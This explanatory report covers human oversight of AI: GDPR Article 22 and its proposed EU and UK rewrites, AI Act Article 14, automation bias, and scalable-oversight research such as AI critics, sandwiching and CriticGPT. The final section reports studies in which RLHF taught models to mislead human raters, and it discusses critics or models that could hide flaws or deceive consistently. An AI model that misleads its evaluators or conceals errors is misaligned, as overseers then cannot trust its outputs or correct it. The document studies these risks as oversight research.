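The dignity argument for Article 22 is that treating someone only as a set of data points, with no chance to speak, can wrong them even when the decision is correct. A person accused of fraud or turned away from a job may reasonably expect a human to listen, give reasons and answer for the result, even if listening rarely changes it.

The argument is strong for accusations. Uber's drivers were accused of dishonesty and faced losing their livelihood, and a driver with a good explanation needed someone to hear it. The argument is much weaker for raising a credit limit, because few people would feel insulted that a machine had decided.

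But the dignity argument supports a hearing more than it supports universal review. A loan officer who silently reviews a file doesn't hear from the applicant or give reasons. A claimant who would prefer the more accurate decision gains nothing from a compulsory human check that makes a wrongful refusal more likely. In the example above, that check would leave 235 more people wrongly refused than the AI alone would, and their dignity matters too. Review on request fits the dignity argument better because it lets each person choose.

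Giving people a hearing may be worth some loss of accuracy, as long as somebody estimates that loss. If reviewers may change decisions only in the claimant's favour, the organisation or taxpayers bear the cost, since some people will receive money they are not entitled to. Other claimants would bear it only if reviewers could also turn grants into refusals. Some extra wrongful grants may be tolerable for a bank or a benefits office, but wrongly granting a licence to drive a lorry or own a gun may endanger others, so the case for a generous reviewer is weaker there.

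Challenges to decisions can also improve the system as a whole, a benefit not measured by the accuracy of individual reviews. If fifty people complain about the same wrong debt record, they have exposed a fault in the data, and correcting it also helps people who never complained. An organisation gets this benefit only if it records successful challenges and investigates what they have in common. Article 22 requires it to consider each person's challenge but does not require it to look for patterns across them.

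### The EU's proposed rewrite

Article 22 may soon change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU data law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission's wording, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions only in the three cases that are now exceptions to that right.

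The Commission's wording would permit solely automated decisions only in three cases, instead of banning them except in those cases. The effect is much the same, although the change would remove the explicit language of a right. The change to the contract exception matters more in practice. The 2018 guidelines interpret "necessary" strictly, so an organisation cannot rely on the exception if it has an effective and less intrusive alternative. Under the Commission's wording, a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, so a lender would no longer have to explain why it did not use loan officers.

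Member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, objected to the new structure. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the change from the Council's first draft. In an April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council presidency said its next draft "preserves the structure of the prohibition". The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again includes a right not to be subject to such decisions, and keeps the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

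The Council's April and May drafts moved the point about contracts to recital 38, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law. Under that recital, an organisation isn't barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), written by a critic who wanted bolder reform, complains that much of what remained of the GDPR changes had moved into recitals and regulators' guidance, which do not bind in the way an article does. This may matter little for Article 22, because the dispute is about what "necessary" means, and judges often consult recitals to interpret an undefined word.

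The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Neither White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) lists automated decisions among the main changes. A presidency note from June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), had also left Article 22 out of a long list of GDPR simplifications. This suggests that ministers did not revive the Commission's restructuring, but summaries cannot confirm the exact wording of the article or its recital. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

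Parliament has not yet adopted a position, which it needs before it can negotiate with the Council. Rudl expects one in February 2027. A draft report would strengthen privacy protections and drop some of the measures meant to ease compliance, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. The Austrian privacy group noyb scored them in its *Ranking* and found that the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, did the most to weaken protections, while the Social Democrats, Greens and Left did the most to defend them. noyb campaigns against the package and chose its own scoring, but the split makes it hard to predict what Parliament will do with Article 22.

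Another part of the package could matter as much to people who want to contest a decision, because it affects whether they can find out what the machine did. Uber drivers have used their right to obtain their own data to defend their rights at work, as Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests from people who abuse that right for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might try to use this against a dismissed driver who wanted evidence for a lawsuit. The Council's drafts are safer for the driver because they require the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. But the May draft's examples of abuse include a request made to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a company facing a claim could try to interpret that phrase broadly.

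### The UK's rewrite

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 in its own version with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles took effect in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When judging this, organisations must consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

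| | Solely automated decisions | Does it matter that a human could have decided? |
|---|---|---|
| EU law now | Banned, with three exceptions | Yes, on regulators' reading of "necessary" for a contract |
| Commission proposal, 2025 | Allowed only in the same three cases | No, under the article itself |
| Council drafts, April and May 2026 | Banned, with three exceptions | No, under a recital |
| UK law now | Generally allowed with safeguards, but restricted for sensitive data | No, in most cases |

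For most significant decisions, a British organisation no longer needs to qualify for one of three exceptions, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the data. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The strict limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could reduce the uncertainty about token review, or lower the standard.

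The UK has in effect made review on request the normal safeguard. The evidence on human-AI teams suggests that this will produce better decisions than a compulsory check on every case if the AI is accurate and wronged people tend to complain. But it removes much of the pressure to involve a human earlier, so it depends heavily on people knowing that a machine decided, understanding why, and having the energy to object. Neither the UK rules nor Article 22 requires organisations to measure how many wrongly refused people do not ask for a review.

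## AI Act Article 14: the duty to make oversight effective

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. Article 14 is about whether a person can keep the system from doing harm, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR is mainly about whether a person took part in a decision.

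### What the Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online guide to the Act, gives the current text. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the company has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Most of the experiments on human-AI teams measured average accuracy, and raising that is a different goal from reducing harm.

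The Act calls the company that develops or sells a system its provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Under paragraph 4, the provider must enable the deployer's overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of their own possible automation bias
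- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The Act's recitals, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allow one of the two to be the person operating the system. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate, so the rule might not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

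How much the second person helps depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. Both will confirm a false match 16% of the time if their errors are independent, but 40% of the time if the second person always follows the first. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which the second person reviews the first one's decision, from parallel checks, in which neither knows what the other decided. Parallel checks prevent copying, but both people still see the same images and the same AI suggestion, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The rule also leaves more true matches unconfirmed. If each person independently rejects 5% of true matches, about 10% fail to get two confirmations.

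The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk.

Organisations do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a bank that installs a credit-scoring system in 2026 and never significantly redesigns it may never have to meet Article 14. Public authorities' existing systems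 must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

### Taking part and being able to correct

Baum and Laux match Article 22 to a human in the loop and Article 14 to a human on the loop. They distinguish the two roles by what happens if the person does nothing. If a loan officer must sign every approval, no loan is granted without a signature, and Baum and Laux call the officer's involvement constitutive. If the software grants loans unless a supervisor cancels them, they call the supervisor's involvement corrective. They argue that a well-prepared person in the corrective role may protect people better than someone in the constitutive role who signs everything without reading it.

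| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Did a person take a meaningful part in the decision? | Can a person notice and correct harmful behaviour? |
| Applies to | Significant decisions made solely by machine | High-risk AI systems, whether they decide or only advise |
| Who must comply | The organisation that makes the decision | The provider, with related duties for the deployer under Article 26 |
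| What the person affected gets | In most permitted cases, a right to human review and to contest the decision | No right to a review under this article |
| Applies from | 2018 | December 2027 at the earliest |

The two articles differ less than this contrast suggests. Regulators already interpret Article 22 of the GDPR to require a reviewer with real influence, and an Amsterdam court applied that standard to Uber. Article 14 also sets a condition of its own, because nobody may act on a face match until two people have confirmed it. It also covers systems that only advise a human decision-maker, so the same employee may have to make the decision and oversee the system that influences it.

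Baum and Laux think this double role can make overseers lose their critical distance. A recruiter who has relied on a ranking tool all year is poorly placed to notice that it is bad. They recommend that someone outside the process review patterns across many decisions. The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports this recommendation, because recruiters and bankers who saw one case at a time did not stop a discriminatory AI.

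An organisation can comply with the AI Act and still breach the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that since the SCHUFA ruling, a lender's decision may count as automated if it depends decisively on a score, even if the lender's staff have all the training, authority and awareness that the AI Act requires.

### How well the five abilities protect people

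Understanding a system helps most when the knowledge is specific. In the bird experiment, a short note about the AI's weak spots helped. General training is less reliable. The Lahore physicians had taken a course on AI and still scored much lower when given flawed advice. The EDPS recommends showing overseers real examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which such exposure reduced automation bias. A provider trying to meet this requirement would probably do more good with a one-page list of the cases the system gets wrong than with a long manual.

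Awareness of automation bias has the weakest support of the five, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. The EDPS describes a more recent example, a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They say the duty will be hard to enforce because awareness of the bias is a state of mind. A single wrong decision cannot prove automation bias, since attentive overseers also make mistakes. Proving it usually takes many decisions, and re-enacting them in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and the logs,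 where timestamps might show that an overseer spent only seconds on each case.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act assigns responsibility badly. The provider controls the interface and instructions, while the deployer controls workload, staffing and the working environment. All of these affect automation bias, yet the Act mentions it only among the provider's duties. They would interpret the deployer's duty to supply competent, well-supported overseers as covering it too. They worry that providers will otherwise just display a notice, and they think the law should require measures that make the bias less likely.

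A warning about automation bias could make decisions worse. Article 14 mentions overreliance but not underreliance, so a cautious provider has a reason to encourage scepticism. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a warning leads overseers to correct an extra 5% of its wrong answers and reject an extra 1% of its right ones. They would fix 5 more errors but make 9 more. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep decisions in human hands. But that error also affects the people whose cases overseers wrongly change.

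Interpreting output correctly is harder to assess because explanations have mixed effects. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with AI advice. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which suggests that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people gain from being right. In another experiment, reported in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. An explanation probably helps when it makes an answer easier to check, for example by pointing to the file entry that led to a refusal, but it can do harm when it only makes the answer sound reasonable.

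Overseers also need real authority to override the system. The EDPS describes cases in which that authority was mostly formal. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were supposed to check the notices but had targets for how many to send. Article 26 addresses this problem by requiring that overseers have authority and support. Authority does not ensure good decisions, however, since most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had full authority and used it badly.

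A stop button is most useful against a fault that affects many cases and lasts long enough for someone to notice. In Allegheny County, a manager who heard from several workers that scores did not match the records could have suspended the scoring tool. When harm takes seconds, the button is nearly useless. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision. People can set limits on such fast systems in advance and revise them after seeing how the systems behave. Baum and Laux give the example of adjusting the sensitivity of a car's emergency braking.

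Feedback and division of labour look more promising than warnings, but neither is among the five abilities. Berger and colleagues found signs that people work better with AI when they learn the right answers, though the evidence is correlational. Real threats are rare at airports, so Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional ones into X-ray images and tells screeners whether they found or missed them. The planted-error tests already suggested for child-welfare staff could give feedback in the same way. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results in experiments that used division of labour. Article 14 allows this approach, since it does not generally require a person to examine every output and paragraph 3 lets oversight vary with the risk and the context.

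### Does negative synergy refute Article 14?

The purpose of Article 14 is to reduce harm, so the test of oversight should give more weight to errors that do more damage. Even if people often make a good AI less accurate, they could still reduce harm by preventing the more damaging errors.

Let *k* be the average harm of the errors an overseer corrects, divided by the average harm of the errors the overseer introduces. As before, *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the overseer spoils. Oversight reduces harm if

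*k*(1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*.

With the earlier figures of *a* = 90%, *c* = 40% and *w* = 5%, oversight is worthwhile if *k* is above 1.125.

The condition becomes harder to meet as AI improves. This table keeps *c* at 40%:

| AI accuracy | *k* must exceed, if *w* = 5% | *k* must exceed, if *w* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.125 | 0.225 |
| 98% | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| 99.5% | 24.9 | 5.0 |

Overseeing a very accurate AI helps only if the overseer prevents much worse errors than they cause or almost never overrides by mistake. A deployer could reduce mistaken overrides by requiring overseers to cite a specific fact before changing an answer, but the overseers would probably also correct fewer errors.

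In some tasks, *k* is naturally high. An overseer who checks police face matches can prevent a wrongful arrest, but can also reject a true match and let a suspect go for the time being. Many people would consider the wrongful arrest much worse. In lending, the overseer and the AI can make the same kinds of mistakes, wrongful refusals and bad loans, so nothing about the task makes *k* higher than 1.

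It isn't enough to say that some of the AI's errors are catastrophic. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. Ten are severe, and each does 20 times as much harm as a minor one. The overseer corrects 40 errors and makes 45. The result depends on which errors these are:

| Errors corrected | Errors made | Harm removed | Harm added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 severe, 36 minor | All minor | 116 | 45 |
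| 4 severe, 36 minor | One in ten severe | 116 | 130.5 |
| All minor | All minor | 40 | 45 |

A minor error counts as 1 in the harm figures. Oversight is clearly worthwhile if the overseer catches some severe errors and causes none. It makes things worse if the overseer causes severe errors as often as the AI does. It also makes things worse if the overseer misses precisely the severe errors, even with the same number of corrections. The harm-based defence of Article 14 would fail for an overseer like that.

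Real overseers could plausibly behave this way, because severe errors may be rare and people tend to miss rare targets. The EDPS also notes that explanations usually clarify routine decisions and may not reveal a system's limits in unusual cases, where oversight matters most. But a grossly wrong output can be easier to spot than a slightly wrong one. Which effect is stronger will differ between systems and can't be inferred from an overseer's overall accuracy.

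The experiments therefore do not refute Article 14, especially since very few of them tested overseers who step in only when something goes wrong. But they do shift the burden of proof, so a deployer that justifies its overseers as a safeguard against severe errors should have to show that they catch some of those errors.

### Blame without control

Another reason to have an overseer is that someone should answer for the result, but organisations can abuse this. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame to protect the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

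Uber's safety driver was watching a television show on her phone before the fatal collision, but according to the EDPS, American investigators also found that Uber's design did too little to ensure that she was overseeing the car. The EDPS quotes Elish's view that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute. It recommends that investigators ask why the system depended so heavily on the operator, as well as why the operator failed to act.

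Companies can benefit from a nominal overseer. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term for advertising a "human in the loop" to make a system seem safe, without explaining what the person does. They point out that a company may also avoid some GDPR duties, such as explaining how its software works, by saying that a person took part.

Articles 14 and 26 give overseers some protection because they place duties on the provider and the deployer, not the overseer. An overseer who had too little time or authority can say that the deployer broke the law. But neither article stops an employer from disciplining the overseer or determines who must pay if a victim sues. Evidence about how overseers normally perform would help protect them. If an employer knows that its trained staff miss 60% of planted errors under ordinary conditions, it can hardly treat one such miss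 as personal negligence.

### Checklists or tests of real overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the system has a stop button and that overseers have had training and know about automation bias. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. A checklist costs little to run, but an organisation could pass it even if its overseers detect no bad outputs.

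While the Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised trials of oversight as part of the assessment of high-risk systems. Under its plan, a system would be banned in its tested form if overseers could not prevent its biases. The final text of Article 14 does not require such trials.

What Article 14 requires in practice now depends largely on harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a provider who follows such a standard meets the requirements it covers. If the standard on oversight is a checklist, a provider may be able to satisfy Article 14 just by completing it.

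Langer and colleagues mention a trustworthiness framework from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, both still being drafted in 2025. Neither they nor Laux and Ruschemeier report a draft that requires tests of real overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier call such tests a possible "gold standard", but expect standards bodies to find them too costly to require for every high-risk system. They suggest that a standard should instead refer to the latest research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist verified by psychologists.

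By July 2026 the standards were late, and EU lawmakers cited the delay when they amended the Act. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and the Commission could use them to explain what evidence of effectiveness it expects.

Tests would certainly be expensive, and small firms would struggle most. Langer and colleagues note that testing requires experts in behavioural research, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that an organisation might have to repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff.

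Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of ten, and a deployer wants to see how its overseers handle 100 errors. The overseers must review 1,000 cases, which takes about 83 hours at five minutes each. If they correct 40 of the errors and spoil 45 of the 900 right answers, sampling error means that *c*, the share of errors corrected, could still be anywhere from about 30% to 50%, and *w*, the share of right answers spoiled, from about 3.6% to 6.4%. The *k* needed to justify oversight could then be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.9. That range is narrow enough to support checks on face matches, if a wrongful arrest is much worse than a missed match, but too wide to settle whether to review loans. For an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same test needs 10,000 cases and more than 800 hours.

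A deployer could finish testing sooner by planting more errors, but overseers who meet errors often may be more alert than they are in normal work. Mixing a few planted errors into everyday work, as airports do, would spread the testing over time and test people under ordinary conditions.

Some businesses may want similar evidence for their own reasons. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Scale AI that finds the cheapest form of human review that meets a reliability target, then tests it on fresh cases. The paper applies the method to AI systems that answer questions about patient records. Two systems had almost the same accuracy without review, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much oversight a system needs. The method also lets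 an organisation set a separate limit on severe failures. It can estimate the effect of review by replaying saved AI outputs with an assumed model of what reviewers do, but this does not replace testing the reviewers themselves.

Tests also need known right answers, which are scarce where fundamental rights are at stake. In a hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider states that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the AI selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the shortlist fails the provider's rule. An overseer might still judge it fair, and the provider's threshold does not determine what EU discrimination law requires. If the overseer accepts the shortlist, it is hard to tell whether automation bias was the reason.

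Planted errors avoid this difficulty when the question is factual. A tester who makes the AI misread an applicant's income knows the output is wrong without having to decide what fairness means. Regulators could therefore require planted-error tests for factual errors and technical faults, and rely on comparisons between groups and independent review to detect discrimination. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if the results are unclear. That would be too lenient for systems that can do serious harm, because overseers who catch no errors could still clearly pass the checklist.

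## AI assistants and critics that help people check AI work

Planting errors works well for testing reviewers when the tester knows the right answer. But AI developers increasingly need people to judge work that is hard to check, such as a long program or a summary of a document that nobody has time to read. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, hope to help these people with scalable oversight, such as an assistant that answers their questions or a critic that points out possible errors.

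### How training can reward errors that people miss

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a language model into a useful assistant. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second would rate highly. The method works because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, but raters can mark down only the errors they notice. If a program looks tidy but has a subtle bug, the rater will probably rate it highly, and the model becomes more likely to write similar programs.

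*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warns that a model could learn to give answers that look good but contain systematic flaws that exploit human biases. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training for human approval raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. Raters who overlook a mistake help teach the model to repeat it, so the harm can spread further than when a doctor overlooks an AI's mistake about one patient.

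### What to compare when nobody knows whether to trust the AI

A hospital could in principle let a diagnostic AI decide alone, but a developer can't use a new model's judgement to check whether that judgement is trustworthy. Even a model that is right in 99% of ordinary cases might mislead people in the few cases where it has a reason to.

Augmentation therefore matters more than synergy. So does resistance to misleading help, which is people's ability to catch errors even when the AI helping them is wrong or trying to deceive them.

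Overseers also use their verdicts differently from doctors. The override formula assumes that a reviewer who rejects the AI's answer replaces it with their own, but a developer can instead keep the rejected answer out of the training data or ask someone to investigate it. The reviewer described earlier, who catches 40% of an AI's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers, slightly lowers the accuracy of a 90% system by overriding it, but is still useful if they only accept or reject answers. Out of 1,000 answers, they accept 855 right ones and 60 wrong ones, so 93% of accepted answers are right. Nearly half of the 85 rejected answers are wrong.

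But an inspector is useful only if they are more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. If this one had accepted 95% of both, 90% of the accepted answers would be right, the same as before the inspection. People who can't add anything to a stronger AI's judgement are in this position, and their approval is weak evidence that the AI is trustworthy. A Google DeepMind paper, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), argues that if AI alone consistently outperforms human-AI teams, there is "little rationale" for keeping humans in most decisions. It calls this outcome the default trajectory.

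This objection is right that people must contribute something, but they can do so even if the team doesn't beat the AI's average accuracy. Reviewers have to reject wrong answers, including those the AI defends, much more often than right ones. Their reasons must also come partly from sources other than the AI, because a reviewer who rejects only the answers the AI marked as doubtful offers no protection if the AI hides its doubts.

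### The first AI critics

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to criticise summaries of short stories and articles. They asked people to list as many flaws as they could in a summary, sometimes with up to eight model-written criticisms to adopt, edit or ignore. With this help, people found about 50% more flaws.

A longer list of criticisms could contain more false ones. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers with AI help found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without (each figure has a standard error of about 5 points). The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones. This is good evidence of augmentation, even against text designed to mislead. However, the experiment included only a critic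 that tried to help, not one that tried to hide the flaw.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell good summaries from poor ones with how well they could point out what was wrong. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities narrowed in larger models. They interpret this to mean that a model can have information about a flaw that never appears in its written criticism, so a person relying on the criticism would not learn of it.

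### Sandwiching

When researchers test AI help on tasks that people can't judge, they can't tell whether the help worked, because they don't have the right answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and experts judge how well they did at the end. The non-experts are in roughly the position that everyone may be in with a much more capable AI, except that experts can still check their results.

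Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. They used existing answer keys instead of experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. The model, a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic chat assistant, helped participants with two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which draws on school, university and professional exams, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

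| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone (best result) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates, no five-minute limit) | 90% | 94% |

People using the assistant scored higher than the assistant alone and higher than they did unaided, although they knew it was unreliable. On MMLU, some asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation each time, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the story.

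The experiment was very small, with five participants per question set. The researchers excluded one from each set because that person did far better alone than the others and better than the model. This fits the design, which needs non-experts, but it makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which overseers of a more capable AI would not. This feedback may have mattered less than it seems, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the experiment.

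Participants were also overconfident. Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers into a vote weighted by confidence. On the MMLU questions where the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

Researchers still use sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people without software expertise who try to get a model to write a specification for the product they want.

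### CriticGPT

Two years after the work on summaries, OpenAI tried AI critics on computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, recorded each bug, and then ranked several criticisms of the altered code. Because they knew of at least one real bug, they could tell a criticism that found it from one that only sounded expert.

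CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unaided contractors.

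The people in these teams mainly filtered out false alarms and did little to find errors that CriticGPT had missed. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. This works well when the critic is honest and thorough, but if it leaves out the worst bug, the team will probably miss that bug too.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer with its criticism found a serious fault in 24% of cases. In a separate check without criticisms, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The comparison is somewhat biased in the critic's favor, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but the critic still directed people to serious errors that had passed human review. The researchers did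 not test whether a model trained with the critic's help would write better code, because that experiment was too expensive.

### How research made people more confident in wrong answers

In the 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people with an assistant may have succeeded partly because they used their own knowledge where they had it and otherwise accepted what the assistant told them. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the study's data and finds that, on MMLU, participants sent more messages on questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on questions they got right (4.5). A second dataset showed the same pattern.

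A rough calculation shows how well that strategy could work. MMLU questions have four options, so people who score 57% alone could know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they keep the answers they know and accept the assistant's answer to every other question, and the assistant is right on 66% of those, they will score about 80%, more than the 75% that participants achieved. The assistant probably did worse on questions that people found hard, so 80% is too high. But participants did not need skill at questioning the assistant to beat its score. The strategy stops working once the AI knows everything the person knows.

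The QuALITY results are more encouraging, because the reanalysis found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on that task. Participants who asked for a quotation could check it against the story without already knowing the answer.

*Confirmation bias* also reports two new experiments, using questions participants were unlikely to know much about. In the first, 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions: one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made an initial guess, questioned GPT-3.5 freely, and then gave a final probability for each option. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Half of the participants also read an AI-written argument for each option before the conversation.

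Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% if they had accepted the AI's direct answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The arguments did seem to help on the questions where the AI was wrong. This result is exploratory, but it offers some support for debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

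Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the AI got wrong (about 38%). Their overall score implies that they wrongly answered about 18% of the questions it got right. They were about twice as likely to disagree with the AI when it was wrong as when it was right, but to improve on an AI with 75% accuracy, they needed to be more than three times as likely.

In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. The researchers note that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competently deceptive or consistently mistaken model.

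The second experiment gave people more time and let them search the web. The researchers hired 106 freelancers based in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. The questions again had two options and covered surgery, Lojban and the same two areas of law. For each question, participants stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, updated their probability, researched the question for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received a list of points that GPT-4 suggested they check. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer.

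| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with web search only (10 people) | 73% |
| People with web search and GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with web search, GPT-4's answer and its suggested checks | 73% |

The suggested checks made no significant difference overall, and they slightly lowered accuracy among the first 67 participants. The web-only group had ten people, too few for a precise comparison, and the researchers did not assign them at random. But there is no sign that GPT-4's answers made people better judges once they could do their own research. Two of the ten web-only participants scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers.

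After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even on questions where it was wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions, so the research had some value, but someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, have lost confidence in a wrong answer. The problem persisted in the later part of the experiment, when participants received $15 for each right answer.

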